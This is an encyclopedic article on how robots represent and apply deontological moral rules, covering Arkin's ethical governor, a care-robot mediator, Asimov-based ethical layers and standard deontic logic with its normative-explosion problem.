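# Deontological norms in human-robot interaction: how robots represent and apply moral rules

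## Duties, norms and what it takes for a robot to follow one

Deontological norms in human-robot interaction are moral duties that designers write into robots that work around people, such as those that hand out medicine, guide hospital visitors, or keep an older person company at home. Common examples are bans on injuring anyone and on repeating what a patient has said in confidence. Research on these norms belongs to machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy in which researchers try to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when they act. The field took most of its vocabulary from philosophy, and engineers and philosophers sometimes mean different things by the same word.

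### Duties and results

Suppose a care robot looks after a man with a heart condition. It brings him his tablets and logs each one he takes. One morning he skips a dose and asks the robot to hide this from his doctor. That afternoon the doctor calls and asks the robot whether the man has been taking his medicine.

Consequentialism is the view that only the results of an act make it right or wrong. Under utilitarianism, the best-known consequentialist theory, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being for everyone it affects. A consequentialist robot would estimate the results of each possible reply. One missed tablet may be harmless, and the patient may stop confiding in a robot that reports him. But a doctor who doesn't know about it may raise the dose, believing the current one has failed. The right reply depends on the drug, the patient and how likely each result is.

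Deontological theories judge an act by the duties it keeps or breaks, and not only by its results. A designer who takes this approach starts with the duties that bear on the request. The robot plausibly has a duty not to deceive the doctor. If so, it must not claim that the man took his tablet, however harmless the lie would be. It also has a duty to keep a patient's confidence. The robot could perhaps honour both duties by telling the doctor to ask the patient, though most doctors would infer from this that he had not taken the tablet.

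In software, the contrast between consequentialism and deontology is roughly the one that *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) draws between optimising and enforcing constraints. A consequentialist program searches for the option with the highest score, while a deontological program rules out the options that break a duty and chooses among the rest. Absolute constraints are the simplest version, but many deontologists allow a weightier duty to override a lesser one.

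*Feats without Heroes* (2016), a paper on how robots should choose actions when information is limited, describes a practical problem with each approach. Adding up an action's consequences has no natural stopping point, because some further consequence might always matter. A duty gives a clear answer even when the robot can predict very little, but somebody has to decide when a moral situation has arisen, since some choices, such as what colour of shirt to wear, involve no duty.

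*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares software agents in a small simulation of rescue missions. Each agent has an assigned task, and a norm forbids entering hazardous areas. The utilitarian agent broke the norm most often, because it crossed hazards to reach extra victims. Agents with built-in duties never broke it. An agent that combined duties with a concern for results also never broke it, and it rescued more victims than either the purely utilitarian or the purely duty-bound agent. The duty-bound agent completed more of its assigned tasks than an agent with no ethics (0.813 against 0.726), but only because the simulation added extra time for crossing a hazard, so this result is not evidence that agents can usually follow a duty without doing worse at their tasks.

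Robot builders use only parts of deontology. On many deontological views, an agent's intentions matter as well as its actions. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, give the example of John, who tries to mislead Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and tells her the truth. A Kantian would still call his action wrong. Because a robot's "will" is hard to define, *Feats without Heroes* recommends looking for the best action and leaving the agent's character aside. That recommendation also sets aside virtue ethics, which defines a good act as one that a person of good character would do. Confucian role ethics derives duties from one's roles and relationships.

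### What counts as a norm

A norm is a rule that a community expects its members to follow in a given context and criticises them for breaking. The three basic forms are obligations (what the robot must do), prohibitions (what it must not do) and permissions (what it may do). The care robot might be obliged to answer the doctor truthfully, prohibited from altering the tablet log, and permitted to remind the patient about his next dose. Prohibiting an act means obliging the robot to refrain from it, and an act that nothing prohibits is usually considered permitted.

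*Feats without Heroes* proposes a compact way to write such rules down:

C → {¬}{O, P}{α, σ}

C is the context. O stands for obligation, P for permission, and the optional ¬ for "not", so that ¬P marks a prohibition. The last bracket holds either an action, α, or a state of affairs, σ, and the choice between them affects what the robot may do. In one of the paper's cases, a care home resident is writhing in pain and asks a robot for a painkiller a few hours early. The robot has instructions not to dispense medicine without the physician's direct consent. The physician, who has left for two hours on a family emergency, had said that an early dose would do no harm, but she did not authorise one. A norm about an action (do not dispense) rules out the tablet. A norm about a state (keep the patient out of extreme distress) leaves the means open, so a robot might use medicine or comforting words,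 though words might not be enough here.

Deontological norms sort actions into permitted, forbidden and obligatory, with nothing in between. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) suggests using a number to measure how fully the robot complies with each norm, so that a controller can adjust the robot's behaviour continuously.

A robot's software also contains goals and constraints that are not moral norms. The most obvious is the task goal, the result the robot is trying to bring about. A robot that fails to deliver a parcel has failed at its task but has not necessarily done anything morally wrong. A robot can also achieve its task goal while violating a norm. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a robot that navigates successfully into a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign on the door, violating the occupant's privacy. The paper proposes treating the sign as part of the state of the world,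 like walls and furniture, and having the robot tell its user about it.

If an engineer sets a robot to stop half a metre from any obstacle, it will stop for a child exactly as it does for a cardboard box. This collision-avoidance limit protects people, but nothing in the software connects it with harm. But an engineer can make that connection. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, describe an unmanned-aircraft system by Louise Dennis and co-workers that has separate rules against damaging the aircraft itself and against hitting hardware, people and manned aircraft, and ranks them. The ranking makes collision avoidance a set of norms that the machine can compare.

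Social conventions are the hardest to separate from moral norms, because by the definition above they are norms too. Standard examples in social robotics are greeting people, thanking them and facing them when speaking. One traditional test is whether the community could agree to do otherwise. People could stop shaking hands without wronging anyone, but deceiving a doctor about a patient's medicine would be wrong even if everyone accepted it. The boundary is blurred enough in practice that Zhong and colleagues do not draw it strictly, and they treat legal rules such as Britain's Highway Code alongside moral norms and social conventions.

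*If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) cites an experiment by Ciupińska and co-workers in which participants met iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, in scenarios where it violated their privacy, their freedom or a social norm. Participants disagreed moderately with the privacy violations and found the breaches of social norms least acceptable. Designers should therefore not assume that people mind breaches of convention less than other violations.

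### Keeping a rule and having one

A robot can comply with a rule that its software doesn't represent. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by the role ethics plays in them. Ethical impact agents simply have effects that matter morally, like the robot jockeys in Qatar that reduced the need to exploit children as camel riders. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. For example, programmers make a cash machine pay out the right amount without giving it any representation of honesty. Explicit ethical agents adjust or interpret general principles to fit the situation, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentions and free will, and ordinary adult humans are Moor's prime example.

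For robots the important line runs between implicit and explicit agents. Explicit agents, in Moor's phrase, act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

One version of the care robot uploads its complete tablet log to the surgery every night. It will never hide a missed dose, but its software contains no rule about honesty, and if the doctor rings before the upload, nothing in the program guides its reply. Another version stores a norm against deceiving the treating doctor about medication and checks each possible reply against it. When the patient asks why it will not hide a missed dose for him, it can cite that norm. The two robots might behave identically for months, until a situation arises that the programmer did not foresee, two rules conflict, or somebody asks for a reason.

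Moor thought that asking for reasons was the most credible way to judge a robot's ethical competence, because people often disagree about the right decision and comparing the robot's choices with theirs would settle little. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) still relies on his categories, and limits its scheme for challenging machines' moral decisions to explicit agents. If a designer has recorded the considerations behind a decision, the people it affects have something definite to dispute. But a programmer can attach a stock explanation to any behaviour, so citing a rule is good evidence of following it only if the same stored rule shaped the choice.

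A robot does not need to be conscious to do any of this. Moor compares it to chess, which a program without awareness or free will can play well as long as it receives the right information and processes it properly. He took more seriously the objection that computers lacked common sense, on which ethics depends heavily. In 2009 he still described sophisticated explicit agents as futuristic.

### Where the rules come from

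Machine ethicists usually divide designs into three kinds, following a scheme that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach published in 2005. In top-down design, people translate an ethical theory, a professional code or a list of rules into a program. This makes the robot's behaviour fairly predictable, but people rarely state what they know about ethics precisely enough for a machine, and programmers can lose or distort part of it in translation. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples which acts people approve of. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a language model that learned from 1.7 million human annotations. A bottom-up system can respond to cases that nobody wrote a rule for, but it may learn the wrong pattern, and its training data may not resemble the case it has to judge.

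*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a hybrid design for robots that assist people, in which principles set from above serve as a foundation and the robot learns the particular expectations of the place where it works. For the care robot, a programmer might fix the duty not to deceive the doctor, while the robot learns from experience which remarks the patient regards as confidential.

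Whether a system is top-down or bottom-up is a separate question from whether it is deontological or consequentialist. Jeremy, a top-down program from the early 2000s, is thoroughly utilitarian because it adds up the pleasure and displeasure that each action would cause. Bottom-up learning does have some affinity with consequentialism. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns from numerical rewards, and *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that a designer who teaches ethics by assigning numbers to outcomes has more or less adopted a consequentialist view already.

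### Asimov's laws, and how common rule-based designs are

The most famous top-down rules for robots are Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by failing to act. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

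The laws contain a prohibition, several obligations and a strict order of priority. Moor objects to the clause about failing to act. Read literally, it might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to interfere with any of its owner's plans that carried some risk.

That clause also makes the laws awkward to classify, since a robot can obey it only by predicting results. Zhong and colleagues describe a home robot, built by Van Dang and co-workers, that rates each possible action from −5 to 5 under each law, adds the three ratings and carries out the action with the highest total. If the ratings are simply added, an action that scores −5 for harm and 5 under each of the other two laws beats one that scores zero under all three, which breaks Asimov's order of priority. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a NAO, a small humanoid robot, with the same laws. Zhong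 and colleagues list it as rule-based because they sort systems by where their standards come from, while Tolmeijer and colleagues list it as consequentialist because they sort by type of theory.

Any count of designs therefore depends partly on judgement. Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful count. They searched eight databases, followed up references, and kept papers that described an ethical machine in enough detail to build it. The 49 papers they kept date from 1994 to 2018 and cover software advisers as well as robots. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the ethical theory behind each machine. The table has 50 entries because one paper describes both Jeremy and a duty-based program called W.D.

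| Ethical theory behind the design | Entries |
|---|---|
| Deontological | 15 |
| Consequentialist | 9 |
| Hybrid, duties ranked above consequences | 6 |
| Hybrid, consequences ranked above duties | 1 |
| Hybrid, no fixed ranking | 5 |
| Particularist (case by case, without general principles) | 2 |
| Configurable (the user chooses the theory) | 4 |
| Ambiguous | 8 |

Duty-based designs were the largest group, and consequentialist designs were the second largest among those using a single theory. No entry relied on virtue ethics alone. About a quarter of the entries were hybrids, which here means that they mixed ethical theories, not that they mixed rules with learning. In half of the hybrids, duties took precedence. One of these is Ronald Arkin's 2007 design for military robots, which introduced the ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action against moral rules.

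These figures predate robots that run on large language models, and many of the papers only sketched a system; few published code. The balance may also have shifted since. Zhong and colleagues (2025) call consequentialism a popular choice, possibly the most popular, because designers find it easy to modify, though they surveyed representative work and give no tally. There were fifteen duty-based designs by 2018, so a post on Robohub, a robotics news site, seems to overstate the difference when it argues that a consequentialist robot is practical but a deontological one is much harder to imagine building. Still, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of research on fitting AI systems to human values, also reports that consequentialism has thrived with machine learning. Most of the deontological papers it covers are theoretical analyses, though some deontological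 ideas appear in systems built around explicit reasoning.

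## Rules as a check on each action before it is carried out

Arkin's ethical governor lets a designer make a robot follow moral rules without rewriting the software that plans its actions. The planner proposes an action, which reaches the robot's motors only if it passes the governor's check. Arkin took the name from the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. His laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a military prototype working in simulation by 2009 and later adapted it for a robot that sits with patients and their caregivers.

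### Arkin's governor

The military governor takes its rules from the laws of war and from the orders for each mission. It stores every rule, or constraint, as a record with seven fields. The example below, a ban on attacking cultural property, comes from Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2012).

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
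| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A text explaining that the ban covers buildings dedicated to religion, art, science and so on |
| Classification | A category for sorting constraints (blank in this example) |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

The governor evaluates only the logical form, which here is true when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark. The two descriptions are for people. When the governor blocks an action, it can show the operator the description of the rule that blocked it, because the description and the logical form belong to the same record.

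Sensors produce images and distances rather than statements about landmarks, so a process called evidential reasoning combines the sensor data with maps, mission information and the proposed action to produce assertions that are either true or false. The perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each object it recognises, and an object does not count as an identified target if its certainty is below a threshold set before the mission. The governor recomputes the assertions every time the planner proposes an action.

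It then evaluates the active constraints in a fixed order. If f₁ to fₘ are the logical forms of the prohibitions and o₁ to oₙ are those of the obligations, an action passes only when this formula is true:

¬f₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬fₘ ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ)

The governor first checks that every prohibition is false, then that at least one obligation is true. If either check fails, it suppresses the action and sends the planner the constraint responsible, so that the planner can search for an alternative.

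In one simulated mission, an unmanned aircraft came across enemy soldiers at a funeral. Its planner proposed an attack because the researchers had set it to attack any enemy it identified. But the soldiers were in a cemetery, which counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table evaluated to true and the governor blocked the attack without checking the obligations.

Under this order of evaluation, a prohibition always overrides an obligation. This is easy to arrange for an armed robot, which can satisfy all its prohibitions at once by holding fire. An agent with three obligations must normally meet all three, but here a single true obligation is enough to authorise an attack that the robot would otherwise not make. The robot also blocks any attack that no rule mentions, reversing the usual assumption that anything not prohibited is permitted.

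Such caution suits lethal force better than care. A governor that banned dispensing medicine without a physician's consent would stop a care robot from giving an early painkiller to a resident in severe pain, and withholding it would break none of the governor's rules.

After an action has passed the rules, the governor decides how the robot should carry it out. It searches the available methods, discards any that would break a prohibition, and picks the one likely to do the least harm to bystanders and civilian property. If even that method would do too much harm relative to the importance of the objective, the governor suppresses the action. Arkin and colleagues describe this as a utilitarian calculation inside duty-based limits. In another simulated mission, the search selected an option that avoided damage to a hospital and a crowded apartment building but carried a known risk of a death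 in a parked taxi, which the robot's prohibitions allowed.

The estimate of harm may also be wrong, so Arkin's design includes an ethical adaptor that compares the predicted harm with the actual harm. If the actual harm was worse, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt". As this number grows, the adaptor disables more of the robot's weapons for the rest of the mission. The researchers state that the robot does not experience guilt as a person might.

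### A governor for patients and caregivers

Arkin intended the design to work outside the military, and in a Robohub interview he gave his laboratory's healthcare robot as an example. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so their faces can look blank whatever they feel. *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018) reports that even experienced caregivers tend to see these patients as more depressed and less mentally able than patients whose faces still move. The robot is meant to watch a patient and caregiver talk and to step in when either person's dignity is threatened. Its rules appear in Shim and Arkin's 2015 paper, *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*.

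The military governor only has to output yes or no, so a list of constraints is enough. A mediator needs several responses, because what calms an angry patient will not encourage a silent one. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the constraints with if-then rules. Each rule has the same fields as a constraint, plus a response output that selects a type of intervention. The robot intervenes when a rule's logical form is true and otherwise lets the conversation continue.

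| Rule | Type | The robot intervenes when | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays too loud for too long | Calm the patient |
| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses too many offensive words | Calm the patient |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the caregiver, apart from remarks like "uh-huh" | Calm the patient |
| Withdrawal | Prohibition | The patient stays too quiet for too long | Ask a question or make a joke |
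| Staying | Obligation | The patient's seat is empty for too long | Ask the patient to come back |
| Safety | Obligation | The patient or the caregiver may be at risk | Ask them to stop |

Prohibitions and obligations have different functions in the military governor, but the software here treats them alike because the logical form of every rule describes its violation. For example, the obligation to stay contains the condition that the patient is not in the seat.

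The yelling rule applies only when two assertions are true. During the first few minutes of a session, the robot measures the patient's average volume, α, in decibels. The first assertion becomes true when the patient's voice rises above α plus a margin, τ_voice, and the second becomes true when it stays there for longer than a set time, τ_time. Shim and Arkin left the thresholds for later experiments to set, but for illustration, suppose that the average is 60 decibels, the margin is 15 and the time limit is three seconds. A two-second shout at 80 decibels has no effect, but four seconds at 76 decibels count as yelling. The robot might then turn its head towards the patient and say "Let's calm down now."

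If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an expert's priority order, with safety at the top, and chooses at random between rules of equal rank. It speaks only the words of the highest-ranking response, but it can add gestures from lower-ranking ones if they do not need the same motors. It stops using a response that has already failed to end the same violation.

Shim and Arkin drew the rules from published clinical guidance, some of it about other kinds of patient. The three rules about anger rely partly on a manual for outpatient treatment of substance abuse. A specialist in Parkinson's disease and occupational therapy reviewed the first version and asked for responses that would not blame patients and rules that would consider each patient's diagnosis. The robot now uses the diagnosis to recognise personal risks.

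The team later put the rules into a humanoid robot and tested how people judged its interventions. *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim's summary of the project, describes how the team filmed simulated sessions in which the robot intervened, showed the videos to people aged 60 or over, and interviewed them about the robot's actions and whether its responses were appropriate. The researchers used the answers to evaluate the model and look for improvements to its rules and behaviour. Such interviews can reveal that a remark sounds rude or comes at the wrong moment, but they cannot establish that the robot improves a real relationship, because being rebuked in front of your own caregiver is different from watching it happen to an actor.

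### Where the checks fall short

A governor can apply its rules correctly and still make the wrong decision if the information it receives is false. Arkin and colleagues assumed that a robot could tell legitimate targets from other people, while admitting that in most situations this was beyond the technology of the time. Their test scenarios supplied the information. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, found that researchers working on the ethical machines they surveyed commonly either used very simple methods of gathering evidence or gave the system the facts, and concentrated on the reasoning that followed.

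Each signal the mediator uses is an imperfect measure of what the rule is about. Shim and Arkin noticed that a patient who shifts position might seem to have left the seat, so they added the time limit to the staying rule. Other errors are harder to fix with a time limit. Parkinson's disease often softens the voice, so a robot applying the withdrawal rule could mistake a symptom for reluctance to talk. If a patient arrives upset and speaks loudly from the start, the robot will record a high average and may miss real shouting later. In both cases the robot would apply its rule correctly to a false description of the patient.

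A governor may also lack a rule for the situation it faces. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, Nallur (2020) objects that the designer of a rule-based governor must decide in advance which rules to include, so the system copes badly with situations that nobody anticipated. A governor as strict as Arkin's fails safely in such cases because it blocks any attack that no obligation supports. The mediator, by contrast, does not intervene when no rule applies.

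A filter also cannot propose a better action than the one it rejects. Arkin's governor can request another plan, but if the planner never generates the option of comforting the resident in pain or telephoning the physician, the governor will keep rejecting painkillers. Dennis and Fisher say that an ethical system sometimes has to gather information before it can act well. Their example is a home-support robot whose owner smokes, which might first check that the owner knows the risks and then not interfere. The mediator does initiate actions, but it can only choose from the few responses its designers wrote for each type of violation.

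A more basic problem with the mediator's rules is that they mostly govern the patient. A governor is supposed to restrain the robot that carries it, but this one monitors two people, and five of its six rules describe things the patient might do wrong. No rule applies when the caregiver shouts or interrupts, which is strange for a robot meant to protect patients from caregivers who misread them. The clearest case is the rule described as the patient's obligation to remain until the end of the session. An adult can normally walk out of a therapy session, and may have a good reason to. The robot only asks the patient to return and does not block the door, but a request from a machine that the clinic has placed in the room still carries some pressure.

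Draper and Sorell (2014), in *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*, asked potential users in France, Britain and the Netherlands about a robot programmed to try to correct an older person's rudeness, and some rejected the idea outright. Jenkins and Draper (2015), who held 21 focus groups with 123 participants, considered whether a robot should police carers. They also asked whether a care robot is an extension of the health professionals or a companion to the older person, since a companion might legitimately keep some things from the professionals.

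Arkin's laboratory moved away from the six rules. In Pettinati and Arkin's model, the robot also looks for signs that the caregiver is inattentive or aggressive, such as averted eyes or a raised voice, and responds by encouraging empathy. If the patient is withdrawn or hostile, the robot tries to improve the patient's mood, and it treats a caregiver's failure to respond to the patient's distress as a separate problem. When they published the model, they were still setting up a study to validate it. A year later, *Identifying Opportunities for Relationship-Focused Robotic Interventions in Strained Hierarchical Relationships* (Pettinati and Arkin, 2019) described an approach that lets the two people make their own decisions and does not impose particular ways of interacting on them.

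### Judging outcomes at the same checkpoint

A component that checks actions before they are carried out can also judge them by their results. In *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) added what they call an ethical layer to a NAO, a small humanoid robot that they programmed with Asimov's laws. About once a second, the layer generates several places the robot could walk to, predicts where everyone would end up in each case, and scores the results, without using a list of forbidden acts.

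In the experiments, a second NAO played a human. The arena contained two locations, A and B, and the researchers could mark either as dangerous. The layer estimated which location the "human" was heading for from the direction of its gaze, and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. It then evaluated five destinations for the robot: A, B and three points along the human's expected path. It also assumed that the two would stop if they came within half a metre of each other, so the robot could halt the human by standing in its path.

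Each predicted outcome receives a safety score for the robot and another for the human:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(d − t)))

Here d is the final distance from the danger, β is 10 and t is 0.25. Someone standing on the dangerous spot scores about 0.08, and someone half a metre away scores about 0.92. The layer classes the human as safe above 0.75, or roughly 36 centimetres from the danger. If the human is safe and has given no order, the layer adds the human's and the robot's scores. Otherwise it uses only the human's score. It overrides the robot's current destination when the scores of the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2.

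Dropping the robot's score keeps Asimov's laws in their order of priority, since the robot's safety can't outweigh a person's if it isn't in the sum. In the first experiment, the robot was heading for the dangerous location, and the layer sent it to the safe one. In the second, the human stood still and ordered the robot into danger. The human was equally safe whatever the robot did, so all the options scored the same. The layer therefore did not intervene, and the robot obeyed. In the third, the robot left its own course to stop the human from reaching the danger. In the fourth, it did this despite an order to go elsewhere, then carried out the order.

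The layer can find a helpful action that the robot's planner never proposed, which Arkin's filter cannot do, but it depends just as heavily on outside information. An overhead camera system tracked both robots, and the researchers told the layer which location was dangerous. The scoring also considers only distance, so it does not penalize the robot for interfering with someone's freedom by blocking their path. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can do much to detect risks to autonomy, or to privacy within a small group such as a family and its health workers. A robot can follow a rule against repeating what a patient said in confidence without predicting the consequences.

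Vanderelst and Winfield found a case they had not foreseen when they added a second human and sent the two towards different dangers. They thought the robot could reasonably have stopped the person closest to danger first and then tried to reach the other. But it went to the slower one, who was further from danger, because the layer picks the single action with the highest total score and does not plan a sequence of rescues. Nallur adds that a small mistake in the code for such scores could reverse the robot's priorities.

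Vanderelst and Winfield propose formal verification as the remedy, in which software checks every state a program can reach. It is one reason for keeping ethics in a separate component, where engineers can examine it apart from the rest of the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had already verified an earlier version of the layer in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). In their test case, a person might fall into a hole. They proved that the robot selects an action it predicts will end with the person in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a similar check, in which the researchers gave every possible combination of predicted outcomes to a governor that ranks tasks by Asimov's laws. Such proofs cover what the robot predicts, not what actually happens. They also cover only the properties somebody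 thought to state, so a proof about one person and one hole would not have exposed the problem with two people.

Designers can also combine rules with predicted outcomes without giving the rules a veto. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* describes a governor for a robot that reminds a care home resident to take medication. One module checks each possible action against two rules: the robot must not disobey the resident, and it must report a missed dose to a care worker if the resident acknowledged the reminder. Another module estimates how each action would affect the resident's wellbeing and autonomy. The governor uses both results, along with expert opinion and a set of character traits for the robot, to recommend an action. The two rules conflict if the resident skips a dose and asks the robot to keep quiet about it. Under Arkin's governor, the robot would not act,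 but this robot can break one of its rules if the other considerations favour doing so.

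## Obligations and prohibitions written in formal logic

Arkin's governor can check whether an action breaks a rule on its list, but it can't derive new duties from those rules. For that, a robot needs a logic, a language with exact rules for deriving one statement from others. Deontic logic is the branch that deals with obligation, prohibition and permission. A program that uses it can derive duties that nobody wrote down and find contradictions in a rulebook before the robot is deployed. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin called deontic logic just one approach to the problem, but a more transparent one than a neural network, because the system can explain its reasoning to people.

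### The operator O and its principles

The most cited and most studied system is standard deontic logic (SDL), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). It adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic. If d stands for "the robot delivers the medicine", Od means that it is obligatory that the robot delivers the medicine. Logicians then define permission (P) and prohibition (F) from O:

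Pp = ¬O¬p

Fp = O¬p

In standard deontic logic (SDL), a robot may enter a bedroom if it has no obligation to stay out, and must not enter if it has one. SDL keeps all of propositional logic, including modus ponens (from p and "if p then q", infer q), and adds three principles about obligation.

| Principle | Formula | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) | If it ought to be that the robot knocks if it enters, and it ought to enter, then it ought to knock |
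| Consistency | Op → ¬O¬p | If the robot ought to report a missed dose, it has no obligation not to report it |
| Necessitation | If p is provable, so is Op | The robot ought to deliver the medicine or not deliver it |

The duty in the last example is empty, since the robot cannot fail to meet it. Logicians accept necessitation mainly for mathematical convenience.

Logicians explain O with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could turn out. In an acceptable world, everyone meets every obligation. Op is true when p holds in all the acceptable worlds, and Pp is true when p holds in at least one. The consistency principle amounts to assuming that at least one acceptable world exists. The real world may not be acceptable, so Od can be true even if the robot delivers nothing.

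Distribution and necessitation together produce a rule called inheritance, under which Oq follows from Op whenever q follows logically from p. A robot that ought to bring tablets and water therefore ought to bring tablets. But "the robot delivers the tablet" also logically implies "the robot delivers the tablet or flushes it down the toilet", so the robot acquires an obligation it could meet by flushing the tablet. The philosopher Alf Ross pointed out this problem in 1941 with the example that an obligation to post a letter implies an obligation to post it or burn it. Some logicians consider the problem harmless, since anyone who burns the letter has still broken the original duty. However, a robot's planner could choose a wrong action if it picked one derived obligation as its goal and ignored the rest.

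### Proving that an act is permitted

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by people. The robots should also carry out their obligations, as far as conflicts allow. A program called a theorem prover searches for each proof, using the ethical code, general truths about things like time and action, and facts about the workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover cannot settle a question, the robot stops acting and consults people.

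They argue mainly that a proof is a better basis for trust than testing, because a robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one, while a proof covers every case in which its premises are true. They expected speed to be manageable, estimating that a robot would need at most about four million formulas, which provers could already handle fairly quickly.

Standard deontic logic (SDL) cannot express who does what, so Bringsjord and colleagues used a logic by the philosopher John Horty that includes agents, which matters for a rule against injury. "The robot ought not to injure the patient" restricts only what the robot does, while "the robot ought to see to it that the patient is not injured" also requires it to stop other people and prevent accidents. Bringsjord and colleagues sketch Asimov's First Law in the second, stronger form: every robot ought to see to it that nothing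 injurious happens to any human. Moor feared that this demand would send robots roaming the world to prevent harm.

Their worked example is set in an intensive care unit with two robots. The first looks after a patient on life support, which it could switch off to obtain organs for five other people. The second looks after a patient in severe pain and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. The researchers compared four ethical codes, named J, J\*, O and O\* (the letter O here is a name, not the operator).

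| Code | First robot | Second robot | Does the code guarantee the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | Must end life support | No rule | No |
| J\* | Must end life support | Must delay the painkiller | No |
| O | No rule | Must not delay the painkiller | No |
| O\* | Must not end life support | Must not delay the painkiller | Yes |

The researchers ranked the outcomes by hand, from both patients receiving proper care (the best) to neither receiving it (the worst). Code O fails the test even though it requires nothing harmful, because it leaves the first robot free to end life support. A designer might overlook such an omission in a long rulebook, but a prover would find it. The choice between codes is partly consequentialist, since the overseers adopt a set of duties for the outcome it guarantees.

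Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, rebuilt the example in SDL and gave it to Hyper, a general-purpose prover that searches for contradictions. They combined code O\* with the statement that something other than the best outcome is permitted, and Hyper proved that the two could not both be true. This took 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including the translation into Hyper's input format.

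Bringsjord and colleagues assumed that the robots always meet obligations of the most stringent kind, so they could derive what will happen. The SDL version doesn't need this assumption, but it proves only that the best outcome occurs in every acceptable world. Neither result rules out a mechanical failure, such as a jammed medicine drawer.

A prover's conclusions also depend on how people write each rule. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, consider the rule "if a person is under 21, that person ought not to drink beer". A robot that knows a customer is 18 can infer that the customer ought not to drink beer. If it knows only that a customer is drinking beer, it can infer nothing about what the customer's age ought to be, although most people would realise they should check it. Furbach and Schon had to add a second rule, that a person who drinks beer ought not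 to be under 21.

### Why one conflict makes everything obligatory

Suppose a care robot has promised a doctor that it will report missed doses and promised the patient that it won't. Let t mean "the robot tells the doctor about the missed dose", and let g mean "the robot locks the patient in his room". The robot has no rule about locking anyone in, but SDL allows the following derivation.

| Line | Formula | Principle |
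|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ot | Premise: the promise to the doctor |
| 2 | O¬t | Premise: the promise to the patient |
| 3 | t → (¬t → g) | Propositional logic: a contradiction implies anything |
| 4 | O(t → (¬t → g)) | Necessitation, from line 3 |
| 5 | Ot → O(¬t → g) | Distribution and modus ponens, from line 4 |
| 6 | O(¬t → g) | Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O¬t → Og | Distribution and modus ponens, from line 6 |
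| 8 | Og | Modus ponens, from lines 2 and 7 |

The conclusion is that the robot ought to lock the patient in his room. Since g could stand for anything, the robot also ought not to lock him in, and every other act is both obligatory and forbidden. Logicians call this normative explosion. A robot that acts on whatever it can prove would have a valid proof for any act. Dropping the consistency principle would stop lines 1 and 2 from contradicting each other outright, but it would not prevent the explosion, because the derivation never uses that principle.

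Many conflicts are less direct. Two residents on different floors may ring for help at once, and the robot ought to go to each immediately. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) defines a norm conflict as a case where φ and ψ are each obligatory but are not possible together. SDL combines obligations, so the robot ought to do both. This leads to a contradiction only if the designer adds a further principle such as "ought implies can", under which nobody has an obligation to do the impossible. It then follows that the robot can do both, which is false.

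A designer could drop the principle that "ought implies can". The robot could then recognise that it owed help to both residents and apologise to the one it left waiting. But it might also have obligations that no plan could fulfil, and its planner might search for a plan that doesn't exist. Dropping the principle also wouldn't help the robot with two promises, because the derivation above doesn't use it.

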